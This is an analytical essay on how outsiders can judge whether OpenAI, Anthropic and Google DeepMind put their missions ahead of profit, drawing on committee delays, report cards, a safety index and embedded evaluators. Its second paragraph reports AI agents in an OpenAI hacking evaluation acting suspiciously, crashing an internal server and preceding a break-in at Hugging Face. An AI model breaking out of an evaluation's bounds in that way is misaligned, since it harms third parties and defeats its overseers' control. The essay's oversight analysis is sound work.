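Some of the most important decisions never become public, or do so only by accident. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for more information had delayed other models too, and that nobody had pushed back. Before he testified, an outsider would probably have recorded none of these delays. Not For Private Gain found the testimony encouraging but pointed out that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee acted. Outsiders also can't estimate what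 the delays cost without knowing how long they lasted.

The public also learned late about decisions that count against OpenAI. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed. No outsider could have logged those choices beforehand, yet they probably mattered more to safety than anything OpenAI did about Sora.

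### Comparing three corporate structures

Lévesque's report of 19 November 2026 for the AI Now Institute, which studies AI in the public interest, compares how Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are organised with what they do. If legal structure strongly affected conduct, the three should behave differently when money is at stake. She concludes that they don't, and that all three put their financial interest first.

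Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, a summary of the report, claims more modestly that corporate structure "alone" does not force a company to live up to its mission. The evidence supports this claim better. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is hard to reconcile with the claim about "any" tension, since two competitors accepted similar terms. The refusal is consistent with the modest claim, though, because accounts of it centre on Amodei, not on the trust. A determined chief executive at an ordinary corporation might also have refused, at least until the shareholders objected.

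The comparison also cannot easily isolate the effect of legal form, because the three labs differ in their founders, customers, age and sources of money too. If Anthropic behaves better than Google, its trust may be the reason, or its founders may care more. If they behave equally badly, Anthropic's greater need for money may have overwhelmed a good structure. OpenAI's changes of structure help a little, because an observer can compare the same company before and after them, but its revenue and rivals changed over the same years.

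#### Mission drift outside AI

Mission drift occurs when an organisation's conduct or stated purpose gradually moves away from its original purpose. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described an "amoral drift" in companies generally, and the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* applies their economic theory to AI labs.

The theory can explain how decent shareholders end up with a company that does harm. Suppose a bidder plans to run a company more harmfully and offers each of its million small shareholders an extra $100 for their shares. Each would pay $1,000 to prevent the harm, but one shareholder's refusal will almost certainly not stop the takeover, so each accepts the $100. PBC law partly addresses this problem by letting directors reject the bid.

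The law review article argues that "surrounding constituencies" may be the greatest threat to the mission at private AI companies, rather than traditional shareholders. That fits what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when employees and a business partner defeated a board that investors had no power to remove. If the article is right, a lab that protects its mission only against shareholders may still be exposed to a greater threat from groups like these.

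Neither argument measures how often drift happens, or how much a PBC's legal form reduces it. A statistical study would need far more companies than Fried and Reiter's three. Suppose 30% of ordinary companies and 50% of PBCs kept a costly commitment for five years after going public. Researchers would need about 90 companies of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. There are too few frontier labs for such a study, so evidence about them will have to come mostly from individual decisions.

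### Checking a lab against its promises

Other assessments check whether a lab did what it agreed to do, without judging its motives. The *OpenAI Report Card* of October 2026 assesses OpenAI's first year under its agreement with California's attorney general. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, almost certainly produced it. The report card refers to a May 2026 letter to the attorney general as its makers' own, and EyesOnOpenAI (2026) announced that it had sent such a letter, with nearly the same wording.

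The coalition gathers public evidence on each subject covered by the agreement and the law, then gives a verdict. It found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for control by the nonprofit "but not the intent". OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board about six weeks before the deadline to have a second director who didn't also sit on the company's board. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

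The most useful evidence on the card is about personal interests. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo held shares. The coalition sees a pattern of self-dealing in this and other transactions. Owning shares in a supplier doesn't prove the contract was bad for OpenAI, or that the owners arranged it. But an observer who asks only whether a decision served the mission or the company's profit could miss that it served the people who made it. The third step of the log should also record what each decision-maker stood to gain.

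On safety, the coalition concludes that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and dismantled its safety teams. This part of its assessment is weaker because it treats the closure of the Preparedness team as settled, although OpenAI disputes it, and counts the small mission alignment team, whose job was to promote the mission, among the four lost safety teams. The coalition also writes that expecting OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit was "never realistic". Graders who held that view from the start may have been harder to persuade, so readers should rely more on the documents they cite than on their verdicts.

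#### When the promise is ambiguous

Even a check against a written promise can fail if the lab also interprets the promise. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, argued in early 2026 that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards its Preparedness Framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had said in the model's safety report that the safeguards applied only when high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked the second ability.

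OpenAI may have meant that all along. But it clarified the rule in the document that accompanied the release, so the rule did little to constrain it. An observer could prevent this by writing down what each clause seems to require and asking the lab to confirm or correct it before it releases its next model.

The group's later complaint is easier to check, because anyone can look for a missing document. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's finding that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including on loss of control, but had not published them for its Astra models. The group can't settle whether this broke the law.

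### Grading safety practices

The Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies twice a year in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven volunteer experts reviewed 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Its results for the three labs were:

| Lab | Overall grade and score | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
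| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | D |

Anthropic led in five of the six areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment. OpenAI's overall grade was down from a C+ in the winter edition. The reviewers were harshest on existential safety, which covers the danger that advanced AI escapes human control, and judged the companies' attempts "entirely inadequate".

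Using the same method for every company makes them easier to compare, and repeated editions can reveal a trend. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the latest results as a sign that the labs' voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. But the index doesn't measure whether a mission governs. A lab can get credit for a good safety framework whether it wrote the framework out of conviction or because California requires one. A competent commercial lab could score well, while a small lab that gave up most of its revenue for its mission could score badly for publishing little, since ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing.

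The index can also treat a case differently from the log. Despite Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the index's reviewers criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. They were judging Anthropic by their own standards of conduct, whereas the log records whether the company gave up something a commercial rival would have taken, so Anthropic could do badly in the index and still do well in the log.

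eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The institute has its own position, too. A list of its announcements on the page of Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, includes a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Independent reviewers reduce the risk of bias, but low grades still support the campaign.

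Some researchers measure disclosure alone. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero on explaining how it acquired the data for two of its models, although OpenAI had described the sources in general terms. Scoring each item separately makes it hard for a lab to pass with a vague paragraph. A transparent lab could still choose profit over its mission every time, but outsiders could see that it was doing so.

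### What outsiders can inspect

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require it to publish a yearly account of its progress towards the mission, in addition to the benefit report that every PBC must give its stockholders. Not For Private Gain proposed eight subjects for the first account. Several would be useful in a log, including every time the safety committee delayed a model, the staff and money it has for oversight, and the contractual definition of "safety and security", which sets the limits of the committee's power. The campaign found no public evidence that the committee's part-time directors had any dedicated staff.

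A prospectus often tells outsiders more than a benefit report, because investors can sue over false statements in it. Anthropic had to disclose its commitments to suppliers and who controls its board, and as a listed company it will have to keep reporting its results. Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken labs' incentives to put the mission first, but also to give outsiders new tools through shareholder activism and securities law. Outsiders can inspect much less at Google DeepMind, because its parent, Alphabet, owes no benefit report and publishes results for the whole company.

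Official records can fill some gaps. A Fortune commentary (2026) confirmed through a public records request that California's attorney general was investigating OpenAI. It also reported that no independent appraiser had checked whether the nonprofit received fair value in the restructuring. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the attorney general for such a valuation, which would show whether investors gained at the charity's expense before any later decisions.

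#### Evaluators inside the labs

In late 2026 both labs began letting outside evaluators work inside them. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

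OpenAI followed on 16 November with its four embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Its protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

OpenAI's programme gives less access than Altman promised. On 12 September, after Anthropic's pledge, he said that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Altman's pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. An observer could record the pledge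 in the log and check it again in September 2027.

A redacted report can still be useful if its evaluators explain how the redactions affect it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of an Anthropic risk report, lists the private material the reviewers used: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers also tried to mark each conclusion that relied on private evidence, so that readers would know which ones they couldn't check.

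Access to models does not necessarily include access to business decisions. For example, OpenAI's assessors might discover that a safeguard fails one time in twenty but not learn that managers rejected a better one because it would have cost $80 million. To judge whether the mission governs, someone also needs to see the budget requests, the launch memos and the objections.

### The disclosures that would help most

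A complete record of conflicts between mission and profit, including those where the lab chose profit, would help more than any other disclosure. Suppose the lab from the earlier example, which refuses 60% of the time if its mission governs and 10% if it is purely commercial, publishes six refusals. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the mission governs and treats the refusals as independent will become almost certain of it.

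If the lab then reveals that it faced twenty such conflicts and chose profit in the other fourteen, the observer's belief that the mission governs falls to about 35%, lower than before the observer had any evidence. The six refusals were real, but a lab governed by its mission would be expected to make about twelve.

Labs could publish this record a year late and leave out customers' names and technical details that would help an attacker. For each conflict, they would state the choice, who made it, the estimated cost and whether the decision still stands. Embedded evaluators could check whether the record is complete by picking launches and contracts at random from a lab's files and looking for conflicts missing from the record.

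The next most useful disclosure would be how often the people responsible for protecting the mission used their power. OpenAI could give the date, length and result of each delay its committee requested, and Anthropic could do the same for each release its trustees objected to. Labs could also publish the share of research computing power that went to safety, using the same definition each year. That share would be better evidence of sincerity than a single public refusal, because moving a tenth of a lab's chips to safety for several years would be much more expensive than staging one refusal.
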